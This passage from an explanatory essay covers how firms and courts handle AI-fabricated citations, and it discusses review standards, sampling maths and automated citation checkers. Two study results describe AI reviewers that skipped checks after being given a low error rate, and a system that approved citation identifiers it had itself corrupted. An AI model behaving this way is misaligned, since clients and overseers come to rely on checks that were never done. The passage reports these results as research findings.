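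A contract can deal with this by specifying a remedy for false citations, such as correction at the firm's expense or the return of part of the fee, without making the client prove a loss. Deloitte's two Australian reports suggest further terms. The false citations in the federal report came from a use of AI that the client had not agreed to, so the contract should require consent for every use, including formatting. In Western Australia, disclosing the use of AI did not prevent false references, so a client also needs a promise that someone has opened each source, and a right to see evidence of this.

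Professional indemnity insurance pays claims against a firm for negligent work. Policies differ, and a firm cannot assume that its policy will also cover a fine or a refunded fee. *AI, lawyers and law firms*, an International Bar Association article by Bana and Mandou-Berranger, suggests that firms that know how well their lawyers understand AI can better judge whether they need more cover. Insurance can compensate a client, but it also reduces what the signer loses by not checking, unless the insurer requires checks or charges more after a claim.

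### Objections

Many lawyers think that existing rules are enough. Under Rule 11, which governs court filings, a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into its basis. Baskerville notes that courts have used this rule to punish lawyers for fake citations generated by AI, and that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 also relies on existing duties. Lawyers made the same argument against a certificate that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, proposed and then dropped in 2024. Filers would have had to certify that they had not used AI, or that any text it generated "has been reviewed", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*.

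But Baskerville mainly objects to a different kind of order, which requires lawyers to mark the pages and lines that AI wrote. He can't do this for a draft he has rewritten several times. He also worries that the labels could reveal confidential work with clients, and that lawyers will avoid AI and charge more. These are good objections to labelling, but lawyers can certify that someone has opened the sources without tracing who wrote which sentence. He himself describes Judge Wang's order as less burdensome.

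Such a certificate adds a little to a signature. It covers specific facts, so it is easier to prove false than a claim to have made a "reasonable inquiry". People without lawyers can also learn from it what the court expects. It may not stop someone who signs without reading, since that person can sign the certificate without reading it too.

Making the certificate depend on AI use is a weakness. Forey denied using AI for research, so by her own account she might have had nothing to certify. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re* (2025), a general order on AI in bankruptcy appeals, avoids this problem by making filers "singularly responsible" for what they submit, whether or not they used AI, and by treating each signature as a certification.

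A more practical objection is that one person can't check hundreds of references. A law-review rule of thumb is ten footnotes a day. At that rate, checking the 141 citations in Deloitte's Australian report would take about 14 days, although a professional could go faster. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell checking software, argue that a safeguard "does not scale" if it depends on a tired person remembering to check.

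Several people can share the reading, and a firm can cut references it has no time to open. This answers the objection but weakens the view, because a partner who divides 141 citations among four colleagues is relying on their word, much as Amadigwe relied on Forey's. The client then knows from the signature who will answer for a mistake and that someone was supposed to have read the sources. For long documents, this is probably the most a client can expect from a signature.

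The third objection is that blaming individuals lets firms avoid responsibility. Bana and Mandou-Berranger argue that firms control much of what determines whether a lawyer can check properly, such as training and billing. They want firms to set aside time for reviewing AI output and to list the tasks that need human control. They also point out that an individual lawyer can't supervise an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) when it takes over work from the firm's administrators.

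Courts have partly accepted this. The High Court of Justice called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that judges would ask about them in future cases. It also asked Forey's regulator to examine her supervision. She said nobody had checked her written work, although her chambers disputed that she had received too little supervision. The signer is still responsible, but a firm that sells faster work because of AI and allows no time to open the sources makes the signer's duty nearly impossible to carry out, and should share the penalty.

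### Whether penalties change behaviour

The best-known record of these errors is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It lists legal decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). By 12 November 2026 it had 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries, according to Hobbs and Hinson. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

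The total will keep rising as long as courts make any new decisions of this kind, so the rate matters more. Charlotin told *Scientific American* that growth had looked exponential in late 2025 but had since levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. His database had more than 1,400 cases at the time of the magazine's article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, which mentions a news story from 19 May. By November, Henderson reported a decrease this year, which he attributed to greater awareness and better AI models.

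The database grew by up to 900 cases in less than six months, but a rate of 400 a quarter would have added at most 800. The difference may be due to older decisions that Charlotin found or received late.

Even a clear rise in court decisions about fake citations would not show that penalties had failed. The number of decisions depends on how many people use AI for filings, how often they include fake citations, how often someone notices and how often a judge writes about it. Suppose AI-assisted filings tripled and fakes became twice as likely to be noticed. If people checked as carefully as before, there would be six times as many decisions. If the number only quadrupled, the share of AI-assisted filings with fakes would have fallen by a third.

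A fall in the number of decisions is just as hard to interpret. Better models may invent fewer cases, which would reduce the count even if nobody checked more carefully. The database also includes people without lawyers, who have no professional licence to lose.

Warnings sometimes fail to stop lawyers from citing invented cases. In April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court penalised a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so at the end of the next sentence, as one judge noted. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught with fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more. But courts look harder at people they have already caught, and there is no comparable record of lawyers who started checking after a warning.

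Experiments offer some evidence that incentives work. In research at the Wharton business school described by Scientific American, participants received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones. Both reduced how often people accepted wrong answers from AI, but neither stopped it. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about maths made no significant difference. Some students said they trusted AI's maths or were short of time.

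Unlike the Wharton participants, lawyers don't find out at once whether an answer is wrong. Most bad citations bring no immediate penalty, and the fines have often been small, though some penalties are harsher. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Researchers could test whether the Tenth Circuit's rule changes behaviour by checking random samples of briefs from there and from other appeals courts, before and after January 2027. This would also count errors that no judge had noticed.

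Consulting reports get much less scrutiny than court filings. The council's solicitor looked up Forey's cases, the airline's lawyers looked for Amarsingh's, and a judge's assistant went through the citations in the Qatar case. A consultant's report has no opponent with a reason to read the footnotes and no judge who must rule on them.

A consultancy may eventually face a much larger penalty, as Deloitte's refund and its suspension in Western Australia show. But a firm has little reason to fear that penalty if it expects nobody to open its sources. A client can change this by having someone open the citations before paying the final instalment.

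## The view that checking should match the stakes

When a firm has time to open only some of its sources, people who want checking to match the stakes would choose them by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. If an internal meeting note gives the wrong date, someone loses a few minutes. If a lease summary gives the wrong date for a tenant's right to leave, the tenant could miss the date and owe years of rent. A firm that checks both equally carefully spends too long on the note or too little on the lease.

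This view is compatible with holding the signer responsible for the whole document. The disagreement is over how much checking each claim needs. Some courts require lawyers to check every authority they cite, but most client documents never reach a court.

### The surveyors' standard

RICS, the surveyors' professional body, has some of the most detailed rules. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has bound its members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026.

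Under RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a surveyor first decides whether an AI output has a "material impact" on the service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence the work. A summary counts if the surveyor will rely on it to write a report. So does a draft of a significant part of an opinion, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The standard treats managing room bookings as incidental, but warns that using AI to write emails to clients may count. A surveyor who decides that the impact is material must record the decision and the reasons for it, and the rest of the standard then applies.

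Before anyone uses an AI tool, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. It must also keep a list of its AI systems, with each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. A separate risk register covers dangers such as wrong outputs, bias and the supplier's use of the firm's data. For each risk, the firm records the likelihood, the impact, a rating such as red, amber or green, its plan for managing the risk and how much risk it will accept. Staff must update the register at least every quarter.

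The firm must also tell clients in writing, in advance, when it will use AI and for which parts of the work. Its terms must explain how a client can object, seek redress or opt out, if opting out is possible. The terms must also state the extent of the firm's indemnity insurance for AI use, if that information is available.

Once the tool has produced an output, the surveyor makes a written decision about its reliability. The standard lists what the decision must contain. The entries on the right are invented examples for a surveyor who has used AI to summarise an office lease.

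| Required content | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The client's scan is the complete, current lease |
| Main concerns about reliability | The summary may misstate the tenant's right to leave early |
| Reason for each concern | The right depends on conditions in three separate clauses |
| Whether anything could lessen it | The surveyor can read those clauses in full |
| Effect on overall reliability, and whether the output is fit for its purpose | Fit for reporting the rent and the end date; unfit for advice on leaving early until the surveyor has read the clauses |

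A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision on whether the output is reliable, and accept responsibility for its use. RICS wants the surveyor named so that a particular person can explain the decision later. If the surveyor concludes that nobody can reasonably use the output for its purpose, the client must be told in writing, with reasons. Clients can also ask for written information about reliability decisions.

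The rules differ for AI that produces outputs in bulk, for example by extracting the rent from thousands of leases. Surveyors don't generally have to write a decision about each output. Instead, they must take dip samples, which are random selections checked in full to judge the quality of the rest. The firm is still accountable for every output, including those nobody checked. The standard requires samples "at regular intervals" but sets no size or frequency.

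Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, argue that the written decision is "not new work", because surveyors already had a duty to judge what they rely on. They give the example of an AI summary that misses how an unusual break clause (a right to end the lease early) affects the client. Having to document the decision is new, however. When RICS consulted on a draft, 61% of respondents thought its expectations were realistic. Some worried that documenting low-risk systems would divert effort from high-risk ones, and asked for requirements that varied with each tool's risk.

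According to RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), its working group rejected this approach as "too subjective" and said it would prevent effective regulation. The group also considered every material use of AI high-risk. So RICS matches checking to the stakes mainly by distinguishing material from incidental uses. For material uses, the surveyor's written decision must cover the same points for a summary of a market stall's lease as for a summary of a shopping centre's, although it can presumably be shorter for the stall.

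Whether a use is material or incidental is a matter of judgement, and RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision. But firms have to record only the uses they consider material, because the working group wanted to spare small firms from documenting the rest. If a firm wrongly dismisses a use as incidental, it may leave no record for the tribunal or anyone else to question. The trade magazine Building notes that firms have no formal way yet to confirm that they comply.

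### Lawyers and auditors

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, ties the amount of verification to the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or one used for a narrow task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives good reason to rely on it. Under the opinion, if a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise tests the tool on some of them and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the rest.

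National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects to both passages. They matter beyond the association's members because the Mississippi bar copied the first passage verbatim. The article argues that experience is a weak guide because suppliers keep changing their tools. It adds that the contract example ignores the consequences of missing a clause, whether the test contracts resemble the others, and whether the supplier has changed the model since the test.

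The article still recommends that lawyers verify "according to risk", but also that they treat anything that could affect advice, court filings or a client's rights as unverified until they have confirmed it. That seems right for citations, which are quick to look up. A lawyer who has "never seen" a tool invent a case may never have looked, so experience should count only if it includes checking. Other bars have been stricter from the start. The State Bar of California's guidance, which it updated in May 2026 to cover AI agents, calls for lawyers to review all AI-generated work, according to NetForLawyers.

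The most careful account of when a lighter check is safe comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the UK. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) makes the extent of human review depend on three things: how much risk of a bad output remains after the firm has designed and tested the tool and trained its staff, how far review would reduce that risk, and how much a missed error would damage the audit. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

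Two hypothetical examples in the guidance lead to opposite results. In one, a firm uses AI to summarise a company's board minutes and help auditors find signs of risk. The auditor must still read the minutes, and must look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary is surprising or affects the risk assessment. The firm considers building a more complex tool that might let auditors skip the minutes, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

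In the other example, an AI tool reads a company's contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has misstated its revenue. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. They have to check whether the results as a whole fit what they know about the company, but they don't have to review each score. The tool can also refer doubtful cases to them.

The difference is in how auditors use the output. A bad score makes the sample worse, but people still test every contract in it, and other audit work may also cover revenue. A risky contract with a low score could still go untested, so the firm has to test the tool thoroughly beforehand and set the threshold with that risk in mind. An omission from the summary of the minutes could distort the auditor's whole view of where the risks are.

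The FRC also says that a firm may decide to retest a tool when an update materially changes its performance, when staff want to use it for something materially different, when problems appear, or after a set time. Central testing gives less assurance if staff write their own prompts, and a more extensive review may then be appropriate. This matters for consultancies, where people often type their own instructions into a general-purpose chatbot.

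### How many minutes to spend

None of these bodies tells a reviewer how long to spend on a draft. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher who works on AI software offers a simple model that does. It uses these quantities:

- q is the probability that a draft contains an error.
- V is the number of minutes someone spends checking it.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
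- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once someone has found it.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

The chance that a check of V minutes finds an existing error is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before because fewer are left.

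Catching an error saves c − R minutes, the cost of an escape minus the cost of a repair. At the start of a check, each minute spent therefore saves an average of q(c − R)/κ minutes. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is above a threshold, which Lijo writes as q† ("q dagger"):

q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, the best checking time is zero. If q is above q†, the checker should keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to q†. This takes κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

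The table works this out for drafts that have an error 10% of the time, with κ = 5 and R = 10.

| Cost of an escaped error (c) | Threshold (q†) | Best checking time | Drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | 0 minutes | 10% |
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | About 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.083% | About 24 minutes | 0.083% |

When an error would take ten times as long to deal with, the draft should get about 12 more minutes of checking, not ten times as much. Suppose a firm has one draft of each kind and 36 minutes for checking. If it gives each draft 12 minutes, repairing or dealing with errors later will take about 62 minutes on average. If it divides the time as in the table, that will fall to about 15 minutes. Almost all of the saving comes from the third draft.

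In this model, as long as q stays above q†, anyone who follows the rule releases errors at the rate q†, however good the AI is. A better AI therefore shortens the check without making the released work more accurate. Making errors easier to find does both. If the drafter attached the supporting passage to every claim and this halved κ, the best check of the second draft would fall from 12 minutes to 8, and half as many errors would escape.

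Lijo makes five assumptions:

1. A draft has at most one error that matters.
2. The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
3. A repaired draft is sound.
4. The checker tries to keep the total number of minutes as low as possible, including those that an escaped error costs other people.
5. The checker decides on V in advance and does not stop at the first error.

The first assumption fails badly for client documents. Finding one invented citation in Deloitte's Australian report, for example, would have been a good reason to look for more. The second is doubtful too, since some kinds of citation fault take much longer to find than others. Lijo's logarithmic rule failed in simulations that used other formulas for finding errors. The fourth assumption may be the least realistic, because the checker's firm pays for the checking while the client often bears the loss from an error.

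Nobody can look up q or c either, so the exact minutes are of little use. The more useful results are that some drafts aren't worth checking, and that a person who underestimates the error rate will check too little.

### A reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested that last prediction on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small AI model, drafted briefs with nine figures taken from three companies' financial statements, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. Some briefs contained one seeded error, a known error planted to test the review. The reviewer could look up lines in the original statements, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Its instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

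When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and every line in every review at 10% and above. The model instead predicts that checking increases gradually. Partial checks had some value here, since a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

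The next test used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate, but when it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of lost time later.

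Warning the reviewer barely helped. In another round, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The fault was in deciding whether to look, since across all three rounds the reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it opened a line that exposed the error.

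The experiment tested one AI model doing arithmetic with costs given in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence of how a partner would behave after hearing that a tool is 97% accurate. It is more relevant to firms that use AI reviewers. Those firms would probably do better to set a minimum number of lookups than to rely on the reviewer to doubt a supplier's accuracy figure.

### Three review tiers

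Few firms will calculate minutes for each draft. They are more likely to use review tiers, levels of checking that they assign according to the harm an error would do. A small advisory firm might use something like this:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example work | Internal background note | Routine advice to one client | Valuation for a large loan; tax opinion; report that a government will publish |
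| Claims checked | Any figure or date that someone will reuse | Every citation and quotation, and every claim the advice depends on | Every factual claim, calculation and inference, plus a search of the file for omissions |
| Who checks | The drafter | The drafter, then a colleague who opens the sources | An experienced colleague from outside the team; the responsible professional reads the main sources |
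| What is recorded | The tier and the AI tool used | A claim log for the checked claims, with initials | A full claim log, the reliability of each AI output and any unresolved doubts |
| What moves it up a tier | Someone wants to send it to a client or copy it into advice | Outsiders will rely on it; the client can't easily reverse the decision; a check finds an invented source | Already at the top; an invented source stops release until someone has rechecked the whole document |

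The tier depends on the document, whichever step someone used AI for. A report that a government will publish belongs in the high tier, so someone would have had to open every source in Deloitte's report, even though the firm's late work on the footnotes sounds like a low-tier use.

The middle tier leaves some background facts unchecked. A firm could check a random sample of them to estimate how many are wrong, and sample low-tier notes to see whether light checking is enough.

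### What a sample can miss

Checking a small sample of citations is a poor way to find a few bad ones in a single document. Suppose a report has 45 citations, three of them fabricated, and a reviewer opens ten at random. The chance that all three fabrications are among the 35 left unopened is 35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43, or about 46%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to open 28 of the 45, and by then it makes sense to open the rest.

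Sampling works better on documents with many faults. A random sample of ten of the 141 citations in Deloitte's Australian report would have had about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 20 that GPTZero identified as probable fakes. It would almost certainly have missed most of them, so such a sample is useful only if finding one fake leads to a check of every citation.

A firm can also use samples to estimate how often a tool goes wrong across many documents, but this takes more checking than people might expect. If 1% of citations were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. A firm therefore needs about 300 checks without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 1%. If one citation is wrong, the firm needs about 475 checks in total, with no second error, to make the same claim. Twenty checks without an error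 might feel like enough to trust a tool, but they are consistent with an error rate of almost 14%.

Lijo applies the same arithmetic to the decision to stop checking altogether. A firm needs about 3/q† clean drafts to show that the error rate is below the threshold q†. That is 352 drafts for the 600-minute error in the earlier table and about 3,600 for the 6,000-minute error, which is more than many firms would produce before the supplier replaced the model.

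Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are correct only if the checker notices every error and errors are independent. One bad AI session can put errors throughout a reference list, so a firm learns less from 300 citations in ten reports than from 300 citations in 300 reports. The sample also has to come from the same kind of work and the same version of the tool as the citations the firm wants to assess.

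### Misjudged stakes and urgent work

The main objection is that people often misjudge the stakes in advance. A consultant may reasonably treat a background note for a colleague as low-stakes. The colleague may then paste a paragraph from it into advice to a client, whose board relies on that paragraph when deciding to close a factory.

The person who chooses the tier may also have a reason to set it too low. A project leader with a report due tomorrow can avoid hours of high-tier checking by calling the report routine. Urgent work can therefore get the least checking, even though haste makes errors more likely.

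One reply is that firms should round up their estimates of the stakes, because underestimating usually does more harm than overestimating. In Lijo's model, a firm might mistake a draft whose error would lose it 6,000 minutes for one whose error would lose it 600. It will then check for 12 minutes instead of 24, and the total time lost to checking and errors will rise by an average of 34 minutes. The opposite mistake adds only about 7 minutes. If the firm doesn't check the 6,000-minute draft at all, the average loss is 570 minutes. But a firm that rounds everything up will be back to checking everything equally.

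Firms can also take the choice of tier away from the person under pressure. Most of the triggers in the tier table are facts, such as whether outsiders will rely on the document, so somebody outside the project can confirm them before work starts. After that, a deadline should never be a reason to move work to a lower tier. If time runs out, the team can cut any unopened citations that the advice doesn't depend on. If the advice does depend on them, the team can deliver late, or give interim advice that lists the unchecked claims and tells the client not to act on them yet.

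A general warning that "this report may contain AI errors" is no substitute for checking. RICS considered letting surveyors rely on disclaimers, but its working group called them "wholly inappropriate" because every client should benefit from a surveyor's judgement.

Firms should record low ratings as well as high ones, although RICS does not require this for AI uses that a surveyor considers incidental. They can then take a random sample of low-tier work each quarter and find out how it was used. If several low-tier notes ended up in advice to clients, the firm needs to change its rules for assigning tiers, even if every fact in those notes was correct.

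## The view that sources and software should do most of the checking

Checking by tier or by sample still depends on people opening the sources, and people get tired, skip things and run out of time. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected 245 American appeal briefs for *Who Checks the Citations?*, and the longest had more than 1,000 citations. Some people would therefore leave most of the checking to the firm's systems. Staff and AI tools would draw on sources the firm had already approved, making a false citation hard to produce. Software would then check every citation, so that any false ones were easier to detect.

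Many supporters of this view sell checking software. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message from their own work that credited a lawyer with a court decision he had only written about. The sentence read naturally and went out unchecked. Their software flagged it later. Schafer, who founded Clearbrief, a company that makes a citation checker for lawyers, writes in *How the largest global firms are operationalizing responsible AI with citation-checking policies* (2026) that law firms expect staff to check citations before filing, but that most never explain exactly how.

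### What goes on an approved-source list

An approved source is one that a firm has cleared in advance for its staff and AI tools to rely on for a given kind of claim. The kind of claim matters because few sources are good for everything. CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, can show that a case exists and what the judge wrote. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the case is still good law. So a firm could approve it for quotations but not for statements of current law.

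Part of a list for an invented English property consultancy might look like this:

| Kind of claim | First choice | Second choice | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a court decided | National Archives' database of judgments | Licensed legal database | In-house lawyer | Yearly |
| Whether the decision still stands | Licensed legal database | None | In-house lawyer | At each licence renewal |
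| Official statistic | The agency's own table | None | Research manager | When the agency changes a definition |
| Market rent | Licensed database of lettings | Signed leases of similar buildings | Head of valuation | Every quarter |
| Client's own fact | Signed contract or ledger | Client's written statement, attributed in the text | Project leader | At the start of each project |

The owner is the person who keeps an entry up to date and answers questions about it. Each entry also needs the edition or version, the dates of the last and next reviews, any known gaps, and the licence terms, including whether AI tools may read the source. When a professional body replaces a standard, the owner removes the old edition and warns every team that has cited it in unfinished work. Client records belong on a separate list for each project because they are confidential and of no use to other clients.

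No list can cover everything, so staff need a way to request exceptions. Someone who wants to use an unlisted source could open it, write down who produced it and why no listed source will do, and ask the owner to approve it for that document. If several teams ask for the same source, the owner can add it to the list.

AI output should never count as a source. Cornerstone Research lets its staff use only AI tools it has approved, but approving a tool doesn't mean approving what it writes. An AI summary saved in a project folder can easily look like research a few months later, so it needs a label and a link to the original. The firm's own past reports need similar treatment, because a colleague may assume somebody checked them.

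### How a false reference spreads

In late 2025 EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. It cited a nonexistent 2022 report by the consultancy McKinsey, titled "Loyalty Economics Report". GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traces the reference to a blog post published six months earlier by a small financial technology magazine. The wording was identical, so EY's staff or their AI tool had probably copied it.

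The Canberra Times then cited EY's report in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated some of the report's false information. EY has since retracted the report, according to Information Age. Readers who would have doubted the blog had less reason to doubt a Big Four firm, and even less once a newspaper had cited it. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* describes a similar warning from GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, that people and AI systems spread "secondary hallucinations" from consultancies' reports because they consider the reports credible.

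False references spread even before AI. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes a nonexistent article in a nonexistent journal that had received almost 400 citations. Such references can also end up in the databases people use for checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that do not exist. A checker should look for the publisher's copy rather than accept a catalogue entry as proof.

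An approved-source list can stop this if it treats blogs and other firms' reports only as leads. EY would then have had to find out who measured the US$200 billion figure it wanted and what the figure referred to. Its report gives the figure once as the value of all loyalty points and once as the value of the unused ones. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that looks up each cited paper and the references in that paper. This would also help when a writer cites a real page that relies on an invented source.

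### What retrieval prevents

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which answers from them rather than from memory alone. In the safest version, each passage has an identifier, and the model cites the passage by writing only that identifier. Ordinary software looks up the identifier, rejects it if it isn't in the collection, and otherwise prints the author, title and page from the catalogue. At Deloitte, the AI would then have had no half-finished citations to complete.

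Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that this depends on searching a known, limited collection, which general-purpose models searching the open web cannot easily do. He adds that a model can still misrepresent a real source. Retrieval also can't help if the search misses a clause containing a relevant exception, or if the rules in the collection are out of date.

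Telling the model to cite only the passages it receives is not enough. Qian and colleagues tried this with a fairly sophisticated search system. The model reached the right conclusion in 60.5% of its answers, but only 43.2% of all answers had both the right conclusion and citations that all led to the retrieved passages. Some of the others had no usable citation, and some cited identifiers that matched none of the passages.

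### The steps of an automated citation check

A full check of one citation has eight steps:

1. Extract the reference. The software splits it into author, title, year and so on. The tool in *CiteCheck* (2026) uses fixed rules for this and turns to a language model only if they fail. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that scanning errors and unusual fonts in PDFs can garble the text, which may make a real source look invented.
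2. Confirm that the source exists. The tool in *HALLMARK* (2026) starts with cheap tests. It looks for publication dates in the future, and for DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) that lead nowhere. If a publisher's website blocks the software, the tool doesn't treat that as a sign of a fake. Database searches come next.
3. Match the name and details. CiteCheck's tool compares the citation with the best record it can find and gives a score from 0 to 10. A middling score suggests a real work with some wrong details. GPTZero's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that some citations add about five nonexistent authors to a real paper.
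4. Find the passage. A page number leads straight to it, and without one the software has to search. In tests of a tool for peer reviewers, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, found the evidence 98% of the time in abstracts but only 68% of the time in full papers.
5. Compare the quotation. The software looks for the same words in the source, ignoring differences such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks.
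6. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. A language model or specialised checker reads both and gives a verdict.
7. Confirm that the source is still current. A licensed legal database can list later cases that criticise or overturn a decision, and a statistical agency's website can show whether it has revised a figure.
8. Log the result. The claim log should record the passage, the date and the version of the software. Clearbrief's customers also require staff to record that they ran the check, according to Schafer.

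Software with good records and the full text can easily confirm that a source exists, match its details and compare a quotation. Even then, a person still needs to review some results. The system in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) puts doubtful references in an "unresolved" group, which contains both real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that partly resemble something real.

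Judging whether a source supports a claim requires understanding both. Finding the relevant passage can also require judgement, if the source makes its point over several pages. So can confirming that a case is still good law, because a later court may have overturned only part of it.

Judgement is much harder for software, as Verma (2026) shows in *Is this Citation on Point?*. Verma altered real legal citations and gave 14 AI models or settings the text of the cited page or case. They detected at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. In court opinions, they detected only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. They tended to accept a page because it was on the same subject, even though it did not support the claim.

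### How GANDR drafts and audits an answer

GANDR, the legal drafting system that Qian and colleagues built, combines retrieval with a separate audit. A keyword search picks eight passages from a collection of about 13,000. A model called the Drafter then writes a conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, an application to the facts, and the conclusion again, citing passages by their identifiers. A simple program checks that all five parts are there and in order.

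The Critic then checks the draft. It runs on the same model as the Drafter but in a separate session. It receives the question, the eight passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into claims and gives each one a verdict.

Qian and colleagues withheld the reasoning so that the Critic would not simply accept it. One of the five systems they compared with GANDR illustrates this risk. It planned, drafted and reviewed its answers in a single session, and during review it approved identifiers that it had just corrupted while drafting.

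GANDR releases any draft that passes its format check, even if the Critic has marked some claims as unsupported. If a draft fails the format check, the Drafter can try again with the Critic's instructions, up to three rounds in all. After that, the system returns the draft marked as failed. In 925 runs, 912 drafts passed the format check in the first round, and the other 13 failed every round.

When Qian and colleagues let the audit decide whether a draft could be released, requiring the Critic to verify 95% of its claims, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The Critic wasn't reliable enough for such a strict threshold. Nearly every answer was rewritten repeatedly, and the rewrites were often worse than the original drafts.

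The 70.8% comes from a test with 185 legal questions. An answer counted as correct if a different company's AI model accepted its conclusion and all its citations led to retrieved passages. The best of the five other systems, a single model that used the same five-part format and was told to check itself, scored 59.5%. With three other underlying models, GANDR's lead shrank from 11.3 points to between 3.2 and 6.5.

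Qian and colleagues attribute this gain to the Drafter's set-up and the format-based release rule, and none of it to the audit. Part of the gain may come from removing the self-check instructions. The accuracy score also doesn't measure whether the cited passages support the claims.

To test that, two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. On the 131 claims where the two agreed, the Critic flagged 88% of those they considered poorly supported, and they agreed with 80% of its flags. These percentages imply that they found 11 of the 35 claims the Critic passed to be poorly supported. The sample had equal numbers of the Critic's four verdicts, three of which are flags. If the Critic passed most claims in a draft, it would probably miss a larger share of the weak ones.

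The two people were project collaborators, and they judged the claims as the Critic had split them, so they couldn't find any it had left out. The audit therefore seems useful for deciding where to start a review, but not for deciding whether the review is complete.

### How GauntletScore scores support

GauntletScore gives each claim to three models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers, instead of to one critic. Two are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of text. The third is a general-purpose model, and each of the three comes from a different company.

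A fast model first identifies the kind of claim and what needs checking. The readers then answer questions about each part, and the system stores every answer with its source and strength. The score starts at even odds that the claim is supported. Each answer multiplies the odds by a number, up to a fixed limit, and a partial answer moves them less than a full one.

Hobbs and Hinson keep the actual numbers secret, but suppose a clear "yes" multiplied the odds by 4. Starting from even odds, one "yes" would raise them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second "yes" based on separate evidence would raise them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both answers relied on the same press release, the evidence would count only once and the probability would stay at 80%.

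A claim with several parts holds only if every part does. The third reader checks the claim unless the first two are both confident that the source supports it, and a weighted vote settles disagreements. Another rule compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. The final verdict is a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true". In normal use, the system also searches the web and public records, ranks the sources it finds and produces a report with the passages it relied on. The report lists opinions and forecasts but doesn't score them.

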